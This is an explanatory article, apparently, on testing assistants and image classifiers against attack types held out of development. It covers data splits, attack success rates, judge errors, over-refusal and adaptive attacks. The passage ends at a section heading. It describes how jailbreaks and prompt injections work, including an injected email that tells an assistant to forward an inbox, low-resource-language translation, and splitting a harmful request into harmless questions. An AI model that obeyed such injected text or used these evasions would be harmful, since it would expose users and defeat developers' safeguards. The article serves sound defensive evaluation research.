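# Testing language model assistants before release against kinds of prompt attack they were not developed on

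## What it means to hold out a kind of attack

Held-out attack testing estimates how a language model assistant will behave under kinds of attack that its developer did not prepare it for. The developer keeps at least one kind of attack out of the assistant's development, runs it against the finished system and counts the failures. The idea comes from ordinary machine learning, where a model that has memorised its training examples can do well on them but poorly on new ones. Researchers first applied the idea to attacks on image classifiers and later to attacks on assistants.

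### Refusals and the attacks on them

An assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude starts out as a network trained to continue text, and at that stage it will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. It learns to refuse in later training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual method, in which people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they rate well. If the raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, refusals become more common. Because the model learns to refuse from examples, it may refuse less reliably when a prompt looks unlike them. For instance, chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that were scarce in their training data.

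A jailbreak exploits this weakness. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past an assistant's safeguards and draw out content that the assistant would normally refuse to give. The attacker starts with a seed prompt, which is the plain harmful request, and applies an attack type to it, which is a general method of altering prompts, such as role-play framing. The result is one attack instance. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, because the assistant stops refusing when the wording changes even though the harmful intent stays the same.

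In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the assistant reads, to override the instructions of its user or developer. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, separates direct injection, where the attacker types the instructions into the assistant's input, from indirect injection, where the instructions are in a document or web page that the assistant processes later. For example, an email that an assistant is summarising might contain an instruction to forward the whole inbox. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish prompt injection, where an outsider works against the user, from jailbreaking, where the user works against the model's designer. By this distinction, direct injection is closer to jailbreaking when the attacker is the user.

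Developers defend against known attacks in two main ways. One is adversarial training, in which they create their own attacks and train the model to handle them properly. The other is a detector, a separate classifier that flags attacks from the prompt or the model's internal activity. A detector can catch an attack that would have succeeded against the model, and developers can update it without retraining the model. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which guards Anthropic's Claude, saves computing by working in two stages. A first check that uses little computing passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a second classifier for closer examination.

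With a detector in place, an attack has to both break the model and evade the detector. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) multiplies the share of attacks that break the model by the share that the detector misses. If 30 of 100 attack instances break the model and the detector catches 90% of attacks, the combined rate is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. This calculation is correct only if the detector catches successful attacks as often as failed ones, which may well not hold for an attack type that is new to both the model and the detector.

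### Request, instance and type

Suppose a developer has five attack types and 100 seed prompts. Applying every type to every prompt gives 500 attack instances. The developer can split these in several ways, using most to build a defence and the rest to test it.

| Division | Used in development | Used in the test | New requests in the test? | New attack type in the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 400 instances, all 5 types | 100 instances, all 5 types | Hardly ever | No |
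| By seed prompt | 80 prompts × 5 types = 400 | 20 prompts × 5 types = 100 | Yes | No |
| By attack type | 100 prompts × 4 types = 400 | 100 prompts × 1 type = 100 | No | Yes |
| By both | 80 prompts × 4 types = 320 | 20 prompts × 1 type = 20 | Yes | Yes |

The random split holds out only attack instances. Each of the 100 test prompts is new text, but the development set contains about 80 other instances of the same attack type. It almost certainly contains the same request too, because each seed prompt occurs five times among the 500. In about 97 of 100 random splits, every seed prompt has at least one instance in the development set. A defence can therefore score well by recognising requests and attack types it was developed on. Akhi's detector scored 100% on a random split and 75.5% on a test with three withheld types.

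Splitting the data by seed prompt removes the first shortcut but not the second. *On-Policy Consistency Training* splits its data this way, using 100 harmful requests for training and another 100 for testing, all in the same attack format. One experiment in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) does the same, and found that a detector's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar harmful goals differed only slightly in most cases. Such a result is useful, but it covers only new requests, not new types of attack.

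Dividing by attack type has the opposite gap, since all 100 requests appear on both sides of the split. This can make it unclear whether a detector has learned the attack or the requests, and the problem is easy to miss. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examined the published test data for one attack type and found that the prompts shared a single underlying request and differed mainly in the text added to it. A detector could have passed by learning that one request. The paper's own test used 850 prompts with 850 different requests under the same attack. It also included the requests without the attack, which helps to show whether a detector responds to the attack or the request. A similar problem arises with judges, the models that grade an assistant's answers. The data for *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) held answers from 16 assistants to each question, so a random split by row would have put the same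 question on both sides. The paper grouped the rows by question before splitting, so each question appeared on only one side.

The last row of the table leaves 160 instances unused, 80 that combine a new type with old requests and 80 that combine old types with new requests. A careful tester uses these as two further test sets, to see whether failures come from the new types or the new requests. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used this design in *The Model's Tell* to test detectors of attacks that try to make an assistant reveal confidential text. They set aside 30% of the confidential texts and 30% of the attack templates, then scored detectors on familiar pairs, new texts, new templates, and pairs with both new. Their measure runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation of attacks from harmless queries. On one model, Llama-3.1-8B, a simple comparison detector scored 0.954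 on familiar pairs and 0.961 on new texts, but only 0.611 on new templates and 0.624 with both new. A test that held out only the texts would have missed this drop. The detector that Zhang and colleagues propose scored between 0.975 and 0.989 on all four sets. A template is narrower than an attack type, so even in their hardest test, the new templates may closely resemble ones used in training.

With only five types, it makes sense to run the test five times, withholding a different type each time. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) did this with four attack families, keeping the withheld family out of both training and validation, the stage at which developers adjust settings. Its detector still caught 99.98% of attacks on average, so a new family is not necessarily hard to detect. The repetition matters because the sample size for any claim about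 new types is the number of types, not the number of instances. If 30 of the 100 withheld instances succeed, the developer knows the rate for that type to within about nine percentage points. But the developer has only five observations from which to predict the rate for a sixth type, however many prompts went into each.

Whether a type counts as held out also depends on the system under test. Akhi ran the same test set, with its three withheld types, on a public detector from the company ProtectAI, which caught all 300 of the prompts that hid their wording in codes or altered spelling. Akhi's own detector, for which these prompts were a held-out type, caught 18.2% of them. ProtectAI's training data probably covered such attacks, so they were probably not held out for its detector. Even without training on a withheld type, a developer who builds ten versions of an assistant and releases the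 one that does best on that type has used it to choose the system, so it no longer counts as held out.

### Counting successes and refusals

The basic measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of attack instances that draw a violating response divided by the number tried. A rate reported for an attack type applies only to the way the tester ran it. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) ran one automated attack with three different settings against the model Mistral-7B. The best single setting succeeded on 69% of requests, and at least one of the three succeeded on 88%.

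At this scale, another language model usually judges whether each response violates the policy, and these judges often make mistakes. The one that Maple and colleagues selected passed 16.4% of the violating responses in its calibration data as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates held for the 100 withheld instances above, and 20 of the responses truly violated the policy, the judge would flag about 47 of the 100. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight judging methods on the same responses. When the method from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, counted an attack as successful, it was right only 53% of the time. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a defence that filters answers with a model much like the judge can score almost perfectly, because both models miss the same violations.

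A low attack success rate means little by itself, because a system that refuses every request has a rate of zero against every attack type, known or unknown, and is useless. The drawback of a stricter defence is usually over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, so test results have to include the over-refusal rate next to the attack success rate. Akhi's results show how badly a single score can mislead. On a test set of 811 attacks and 418 harmless prompts, a fixed rule that called everything an attack reached an F1 score of 79.5%, higher than the trained detector's 77.9%. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Another public detector, from the company deepset, caught every attack but also flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

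The choice of harmless prompts matters as much as the choice of attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested detectors on withheld jailbreaks, some using new strategies, and on 5,000 real conversations with Claude, where refusals rose by 0.38%. The later two-stage system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Few ordinary conversations come near a forbidden subject, so a system with a refusal rate this low could still frequently refuse chemistry teachers, for example. Akhi's test set therefore includes harmless prompts that contain the vocabulary of attacks, such as a programming question about ignoring whitespace.

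Both numbers hold only under a particular threat model, which states what the attacker may change, know and try. Maple and colleagues allow the attacker one text prompt, with no view of the model's internals and no second attempt after seeing the answer. Nasr and colleagues assume large computing resources and, in their most generous setting, full access to the model's parameters. A 5% success rate under the first threat model is almost no guide to the success rate under the second.

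### Fixed sets and adaptive attackers

A held-out set is normally a fixed list of prompts, written in advance and not changed in response to the defence. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to beat a particular defence, often over many rounds of trial and error. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Against most of the 12, the success rate rose above 90%.

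The ranking of defences can also depend on the kind of attack used to test them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) compares two ways of training a model to respond to an altered prompt as it would to the plain one. The first trains the model's outputs to match, and the second trains its internal activity to match. On one set of tasks with the open model GPT-OSS-20B, fixed prompt injections succeeded 4.4% of the time against the first method and 29.6% against the second. When an attacker model was trained against each defended system, its attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time against the first and 37.0% against the second. The adaptive figures come from a different set of tasks, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. But Shah and colleagues report that the first method generally did better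 on the fixed tests for this model, so a developer who ran only those tests would have chosen the method that did worse against the trained attacker.

Fixed tests are still useful. An adaptive attack proves that a weakness exists if it succeeds, but its failure may only show that the attacker ran out of skill or money. Results are also hard to compare because each defence faces its own attacker, and Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank defences. Adaptive attacks also do not isolate how a system handles new types of attack, because the attacker can succeed with a small change to an old type. A fixed held-out set can isolate this, since it tests every system on the same unfamiliar type, and anyone with the prompts can repeat the test. However, it measures average performance on those prompts, which sets no upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve. Rando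 and colleagues think that newer models may well have improved in the average case and have barely improved in the worst case.

The main difficulty with both methods is that a developer can withhold only attacks that somebody already knows. Adversarial training has the same limit. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, while attackers keep looking for new failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers have made their safeguards much more laborious to defeat, but that both human experts and attack algorithms still defeat them consistently.

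Withholding a known type of attack only imperfectly simulates not knowing about it. The model's general training text may include descriptions of a published attack even if the safety team never used them. Known types are also not a random sample of future types, because people invent new attacks largely because the old ones have stopped working, and they keep the ones that succeed. The attack success rate on withheld types is therefore more likely to understate the danger from future types than to overstate it, and the test provides no way to work out by how much.

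## The image classifier test that set the pattern

An image classifier gives each photograph a label from a fixed list, such as "black swan" or "espresso maker". An attacker can alter a photograph so that the classifier picks the wrong label but a person can still recognise the image. In 2019 the usual defence was adversarial training, and researchers mostly tested the trained classifiers with the same attack type used in training. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on attack types left out of training. They give the example of online advertisers, who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers that learned from the previous generation of ads.

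Their test, ImageNet-UA, uses photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. It measures accuracy under attack, which is the share of attacked images that the classifier still labels correctly. Unlike with an attack success rate, a higher number is better. Some of the same researchers later rewrote the paper with new attacks and a new score.

### Measuring how far an image has changed

The colour photographs in these experiments are 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph consists of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The distortion size, ε, limits how far an attack may change these numbers. Without a limit, an attacker could replace the photograph with a different one.

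The most common limit, L-infinity, allows each number in the image to change by at most ε. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), which announced the work, gives an example with ε = 32. A person can still tell what the image shows, but a standard network confidently mislabels it. The L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes across the whole image. With an L2 limit of 4,800, an attacker could change every number by about 12, or only about 350 of them by the full 255. A third limit, L1, caps the sum of the sizes of the changes.

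The attacker searches for the most damaging distortion within the limit. Kang and colleagues pick a wrong label at random for each image and calculate how a small change to each number would affect the network's confidence in that label. They take a step in the direction that most increases this confidence, pull the image back if it has passed the limit, and repeat this up to 200 times. The search, called projected gradient descent, requires access to the network's parameters.

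### The held-out attacks

L-infinity and L2 are the attacks that a developer may know about and train on. The test holds out six others. L1 is the closest to them, since it also changes pixel values directly. The remaining five produce distortions of a different character:

- Elastic warps the image. It shifts each pixel a short distance and smooths the shifts so that neighbouring pixels move together.
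- JPEG alters the numbers in the compressed form of the image, then rebuilds the picture from them.
- Fog covers parts of the scene with artificial fog.
- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts their brightness and direction.
- Gabor overlays a textured noise pattern and adjusts features such as its orientation.

Kang and colleagues designed the last four themselves, because few existing attacks outside the L1, L2 and L-infinity family were both fast and usable on any set of images. They define an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer does not know about and that does not change the label a person would give the image. They ask researchers not to train on the six attacks, but they allow training on anything else.

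Each of these attacks searches over the settings of its effect, for example by using the network's gradients to determine where the fog is thickest. Randomly placed fog or snow hardly affects a classifier, while the optimised versions cause confident mistakes. The optimised snow outperformed heavy random snow even though it was fainter.

The image test uses a held-out attack type that is also adaptive, since the search fits each attack to the model being tested.

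### A score relative to a prepared defence

If a classifier keeps 50% accuracy under both Fog and JPEG, the two figures are hard to compare because one attack may be much harder to withstand than the other. Attack sizes don't help, since a size of 2 for JPEG and a size of 2 for Elastic are on different scales. Kang and colleagues solve this by comparing each defence with one trained on the attack being tested.

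The reference score is the Adversarial Training Accuracy, or ATA. For an attack A at size ε, the researchers adversarially train several models against A, each at a different attack size, and then attack all of them with A at size ε. ATA(A, ε) is the best accuracy any of them reaches. The training size can differ from ε because this sometimes gives higher accuracy. All the reference models for the ImageNet test use ResNet-50, a standard network design.

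The score for a single attack is the Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. It adds up a model's accuracies at six sizes and divides by the sum of the reference accuracies at the same sizes:

UAR(A) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁) + … + Acc(A, ε₆)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Here are the published reference values for Elastic, with accuracies for an invented model underneath.

| Elastic distortion size | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
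|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA (%) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Invented model (%) | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 2 | 242 |

The invented model's UAR is 100 × 242 / 402.3, or about 60. Its accuracy is roughly 60% of what a developer could have achieved by training on Elastic. OpenAI explains that a score near 100 means the model does about as well as a defence with prior knowledge of the attack.

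A single model rarely reaches 100, even against the attack it trained on, because the reference uses the accuracy of whichever model does best at each distortion size. The sum gives small distortions more weight than large ones. A model that matched the reference at the four smaller sizes and got every image wrong at the two larger ones would still score 80. Anyone mainly worried about strong attacks therefore needs the six accuracies as well as the score.

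The overall result is the mUAR, the plain average of the UAR for L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

### Choosing the six sizes

The choice of sizes can change the conclusion. The invented model would have scored 81 with only the three smaller Elastic sizes and 27 with only the three larger ones. Kang and colleagues found the same problem in a real model they had trained on L2 distortions, which seemed to resist Elastic well at small sizes but failed at large ones.

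They therefore set the range of sizes for each attack by a fixed procedure. The range starts at the largest distortion that a model trained on the attack can handle almost as well as an ordinary model handles clean images, which on their data meant an accuracy within 3 points of 87%. It ends at the first size that either pushes the trained model's accuracy below 25% or makes the images confusing to people. The second condition matters because a wrong label isn't clearly a mistake if a person can't identify the object either.

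Between these two ends they double the size repeatedly and calculate the ATA at each step. They then keep the six sizes whose ATA values differ least, in total, from those of the L-infinity attack at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The L-infinity values run from 84.6% down to 12.9%. For Gabor, the range runs from 6.25 to 3,200 and contains ten sizes. They keep 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600, with ATA values from 84.0% down to 14.6%.

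The match is very good for Gabor but much worse for Fog, where the reference accuracy is still 64.7% at the largest size, probably because denser fog would hide the object from people too. The largest JPEG size is too strong, leaving even the prepared defence with only 1.1% accuracy. The six attacks are therefore only roughly equal in strength.

Calibration takes a lot of computing because it requires training a series of models against each held-out attack, but the tester only has to do it once. Another developer can then use the published sizes and ATA values to calculate a UAR from six evaluations, with no extra training. The procedure requires a number that can be raised to make the attack gradually stronger, and attacks on text generally have no such number.

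### What 48 models showed

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 models against the six attack types in the test and two others, L-infinity and L2. They used only 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes to reduce computation. The models trained against L-infinity and L2 show how far protection carries over to attacks not used in their training.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | UAR against L-infinity | UAR against L2 | mUAR |
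|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, size 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
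| Both, sizes 16 and 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

As the L-infinity distortions used in training increase to size 4, the model's scores against L-infinity attacks and against held-out attacks (mUAR) both rise. After size 8, the L-infinity score rises from 82.6 to 89.1 and stays close to that, while the mUAR falls from 42.2 to 37.5 and then to 31.8. A developer who tested only with L-infinity would have picked the model trained at size 16, which does worse against the held-out attacks than the model trained at size 4.

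Some of this decline could come from the model getting worse at recognising photographs, since accuracy on clean images also falls. However, the model trained on L2 at size 4,800 has the lowest clean accuracy and still has an mUAR of 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that heavy L-infinity training fits the model to L-infinity distortions at the expense of others. Even closely related L2 distortions become harder for it. OpenAI describes the same pattern with L1 distortions, where more training against L-infinity first raised and then lowered the model's resistance.

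L2 training did much better, raising the mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7 and improving the score against every held-out attack except Fog. Protection therefore carried over to some unfamiliar attacks, including Elastic, Gabor and Snow, whose distortions look nothing like the ones in training. It was still far weaker than preparing for an attack would achieve, since the best score by any model in the study was above 80 for every attack and often above 90.

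The researchers then tried joint training, in which they attacked each image with both L-infinity and L2 and trained on the version that the model handled worse. This took twice as much computing and raised the mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. The small gain is perhaps not surprising, because the two attacks are similar and a model learns little from the second that it could not learn from the first.

Training on L-infinity together with a less similar attack gave poor results against those two attacks. A model trained on Elastic alone at size 4 had a UAR of 81 against Elastic, and adding L-infinity at size 8 reduced it to 65. The published comparison for this pair covers only the two attacks used in training, so it doesn't show whether a more varied mixture would help against a third.

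Methods that used no attacks in training gave smaller gains but reduced ordinary accuracy little or not at all. AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each training image, raised the mUAR of a standard network from 13.2 to 23.2. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0.

### The rewritten version

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later revised *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), replacing most of the test. The revised version keeps the title and original date but includes models from as late as 2023.

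The new collection has 19 attacks, all outside the L1, L2 and L-infinity family. Each is a function that takes an image and a set of adjustable values and returns a distorted image. The distortion size limits those values rather than the pixels, so a small setting can still change many pixels.

Eight of the 19 form the test. Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor remain from the first version. The four newcomers are:

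- Wood, which lays concentric rings over the image, like the grain of a tree trunk.
- Glitch, which greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- Kaleidoscope, which adds coloured polygons.
- Pixel, which lowers the resolution block by block.

The other eleven attacks, which now include Fog, are for developers to use while tuning a defence, so that the eight stay held out. They are also for a fuller check afterwards. But Whirlpool, one of the eleven, moves pixels around much as Elastic, one of the eight, does, so tuning on it may well partly prepare a defence for the test.

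The rules are stricter than in the first version. A defence may not use the eight test attacks, and it must let the attacker calculate gradients, because earlier defences that hid them proved ineffective.

The new score, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2, is simpler than mUAR:

UA2 = (1/8) × [Acc(A₁, ε₁) + … + Acc(A₈, ε₈)]

UA2 is the average accuracy against the eight attacks, with one distortion size for each. Kaufmann and colleagues publish low, medium and high sizes and use the medium ones for the main score. Dropping the division by ATA makes the score easier to read, because a UA2 of 20 means that the model labels 20% of the attacked images correctly on average, but the score no longer reflects how well a prepared defence would have done.

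Human raters chose the right label for 91.2% of the attacked images and 95.4% of the clean ones, so the medium distortions generally leave the objects recognisable. Glitch was the exception, as raters labelled only 80.2% of its images correctly and marked 16% as corrupted or ambiguous. A low score against Glitch therefore counts slightly less against a classifier than a low score against the other attacks.

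### High scores without L-infinity robustness

In the rewritten version, several models with no resistance to L-infinity attacks do quite well against the eight unfamiliar ones. The L-infinity column below is for distortions of size 4 on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under L-infinity (%) | UA2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no defence | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, trained on L-infinity at size 8 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 |
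| ResNet-50, trained on L2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 |
| Swin-base, no adversarial training | 85.3 | 0.0 | 15.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| ViT-base, trained on L-infinity at size 4 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 |

ConvNeXt-V2-large gets every image wrong under the L-infinity attack, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained on L-infinity. The two networks differ in design and training data, so this comparison is not evidence against adversarial training, which raised ResNet-50's score from 1.6 to 10.0. But a test with L-infinity alone would rank the two models in the wrong order for unfamiliar attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues find that robustness to L-infinity and robustness to unfamiliar attacks are correlated among adversarially trained models, but that modern networks can gain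 one without the other. They attribute much of the progress to larger scale, data augmentation and pretraining without labels.

DINOv2's top UA2 result of 27.7% may be too high, because it comes from the same basic search that missed harmful distortions in the L-infinity test. DINOv2 seemed to have some natural resistance to L-infinity, with 15.3% accuracy under that search. When the researchers used a stronger search within the same limit, its accuracy fell to 0.0%, while the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%.

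On ResNet-50, the advantage of L2 training over L-infinity training also comes entirely from one attack, JPEG. The L2 model has a UA2 score of 13.9% and the L-infinity model 10.0%. Against JPEG alone, the L2 model scores 39.7% and the L-infinity model 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%. A score averaged over eight attacks can therefore depend heavily on which eight the tester chose.

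Average accuracy also depends heavily on the search for attack settings. Accuracy was 74.1% after trying 1,000 random settings for each image, but 7.2% after the gradient-based search. Optimising the attacks even changes the ranking of models. Against unoptimised attacks, the undefended ResNet-50 scores 55.2% and the L2-trained one 43.2%, so adversarial training appears to do harm. When the attacks are optimised against each model, the scores are 1.6% and 13.9%. Testing on a fixed set of distorted images would therefore have ranked the less robust model higher, even with all the right attack types included.

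Some defences improved on plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, adding an augmentation method called PixMix to L-infinity training at size 4 raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%. Another method, which learns to generate the distortions it trains on, reached 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L-infinity training. On 100 ImageNet classes, the best defence scored 29.5%, compared with 25.0% for L2 training. It limits distortions by an estimate of how different two images look to a person, and it penalises unstable internal features. These gains are useful, but even the best models still misclassify about half of the attacked images on CIFAR-10 and about 70% on the ImageNet classes.

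### Image research in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use "unseen" for very different degrees of novelty. In *MAPE* (2026), the "unknown types" are other search algorithms that work within the same L-infinity limit of 8. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the unseen attacks are L1 and L2 distortions, and the defences try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. One defence, tuned on L-infinity, kept 49.6% accuracy against L1 and 63.3% against L2 on CIFAR-10. By the standard of ImageNet-UA, L1 and L2 distortions are still fairly similar to the training attack, so these results are weak evidence of how the defence would handle Elastic or Snow.

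A model trained on one size of distortion can fail on the same kind of distortion at another size. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a classifier on L-infinity distortions of size 1. Its accuracy was 86.8% at that size and 20.5% at size 8. They propose a single network that takes the expected size as an input and adjusts its internal activity accordingly. On CIFAR-10 it reached 45.2% at size 8, slightly better than the 43.1% of a model trained only for that size. With a harder set of images and a larger network, it reached 21.8%, compared with 39.6% for the specialised model.

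The gap is wider between attacks that limit the change to each pixel and attacks that alter the image as a whole. *TaFD* (2026) describes the two as placing conflicting demands on training, since a model must withstand fine local changes to resist the first and ignore large changes in shape or colour to resist the second. The paper lists this conflict as still a key obstacle to defending against both.

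Another unresolved question is whether an average is the right summary. UA2 weights the eight attack types equally, as if each were equally likely to come up, but a real attacker can try all of them and keep whichever works. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) report both average and worst-case accuracy for CIFAR-10 models facing twelve attacks, including the eight from the rewritten ImageNet-UA. A model trained on L2 attacks had 70.0% accuracy against L2 and 44.3% on average over the twelve. Its accuracy was 0.1% when an image counted as correct only if the model withstood all twelve attacks on it.

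Most of that collapse comes from a warping attack called StAdv, which alone cut the model's accuracy to 0.8%. The best of their improved models reached 8.4% on the stricter measure but lost about 7 points of ordinary accuracy. An earlier comparison, *MultiRobustBench* (2023), ran 180 attacks on 16 models and found that no model beat random guessing in the worst case.

Dai and colleagues assume that developers will miss some attacks, and ask how quickly a model can recover. Under their standard, the error rate may rise for a limited period after a new attack appears, but the developer must then bring it back down. Between attacks, the model should stay reliable against all those known so far.

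The method adds a penalty during training when an attack moves the model's outputs far from its outputs on the clean image. It is based on a theorem that bounds the difference between a model's losses under two attacks. The bound grows with how far each attack moves the outputs. The developer can directly reduce only the known attack's contribution to the bound. This may also reduce the unknown attack's contribution, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

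The penalty often helped a lot. A model trained on L2 attacks had 2.1% accuracy against StAdv, an attack not used in its training, while a model trained with the penalty had 48.2%. A similar experiment with the penalty at half that strength gave only 17.4%. A developer has to choose the strength before the new attack exists, so the higher accuracy may be hard to achieve deliberately.

Training a model on a new attack can also weaken its defense against an older one. When the researchers trained the ordinary L2 model further on StAdv alone, its accuracy against L2 fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 62.2%. After four attacks appeared one by one, the best version of their method that kept training on the older attacks produced a model that classified 34.9% of images correctly under all four, after a total of about 27 hours of training. Training on all four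 from the start gave 37.4% and took about 61 hours.

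## Which assumptions about similar attacks fail for text

Training an image classifier against one attack often failed to protect it against others. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) trained each classifier against one attack and tested it on five. The table gives accuracy in per cent on attacked images from 100 ImageNet classes. StAdv warps the image, and ReColorAdv shifts its colours.

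| Trained against | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 |
| L2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 |
| JPEG | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 |
| StAdv | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 |
| ReColorAdv | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 |

Training on L2 attacks gave some protection against every attack. The other defences mostly gave little protection against attacks they were not trained on, and the classifier trained on ReColorAdv misclassified almost every image under the other four attacks.

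Protection against jailbreaks may well transfer no worse than this. What image researchers had, and text researchers mostly lack, was a way to measure how strong each attack was and how far it lay from the ones in training. Their measurements relied on five assumptions:

1. The attacked input stays close to an original, and the right answer for the original is still right.
2. Each attack has a size that testers can raise and match to the sizes of other attacks.
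3. One measure of distance can cover several attack types.
4. A search that uses the network's gradients comes near the worst case.
5. Each attack has a strong reference defence, which testers can use to normalise the scores.

None of the five holds perfectly for images. For text they mostly fail.

### Staying close to an original

An attack on a classifier has to leave the true label unchanged, which Kang and colleagues made part of their definition. If an attacker turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". A limit on pixel changes enforces this requirement only roughly, because a bright sticker in the corner of a photograph changes some pixels a great deal without changing what the photograph shows. Rando and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

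They argue that jailbreaks have no comparable limit. The developer of an assistant wants certain outputs never to appear, whatever the prompt. If the assistant gives working instructions for a bomb, it has failed, whether the prompt was one word away from the plain request, three pages of fiction or a string of random characters. The attacker has no original prompt to stay close to, so any limit on the change is arbitrary.

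An attack on an assistant needs no distortion limit because of what the developer forbids, and this is as true of images as of text. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) attacked assistants that accept both. They started from an image of random pixels and set an arbitrarily large distortion limit, since their only aim was to make the assistant produce toxic text. They reported the distortion to show how easy the attack was, but saw no inherent reason to keep it small. Much the same pixel search would need a distortion limit if the target were a classifier.

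Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define a jailbreak as a malicious seed prompt transformed into another prompt with the same intent, which the model then answers. There is no scale for "same intent" that would measure how far the new prompt is from the seed, so testers usually don't compare the two prompts and instead have a judge check whether the response answers the seed prompt.

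That check can give badly wrong results. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) translated 50 harmful requests into languages scarce in training data and sent them to three open models. When every response without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, the attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases. When a language model graded how specific and convincing each answer was, the figure was 2.7%. The researchers then read the 50 final responses from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, probably because the model took translation to be the task. The rules of the image test would not have allowed a distortion this large, because it changed the right answer.

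Rando and colleagues also question the view that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than image attacks. The correct label for an image depends on the image, since "guacamole" is right for guacamole and wrong for a cat, while an assistant only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that the same knowledge can be expressed in many forms. An attacker can split a harmful request into harmless questions and combine the answers, so that no single prompt or response looks like a violation. Some violations also matter very little, such as when an assistant repeats a harmful passage the user supplied, because the user learns nothing from it.

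Half of the assumption holds for prompt injection. The user's task is fixed, so a tester can often check exactly whether an attack succeeded, for example by seeing whether the assistant sent an email it should not have. But the attacker can still write anything in the document the assistant reads.

### Sizes that testers can match

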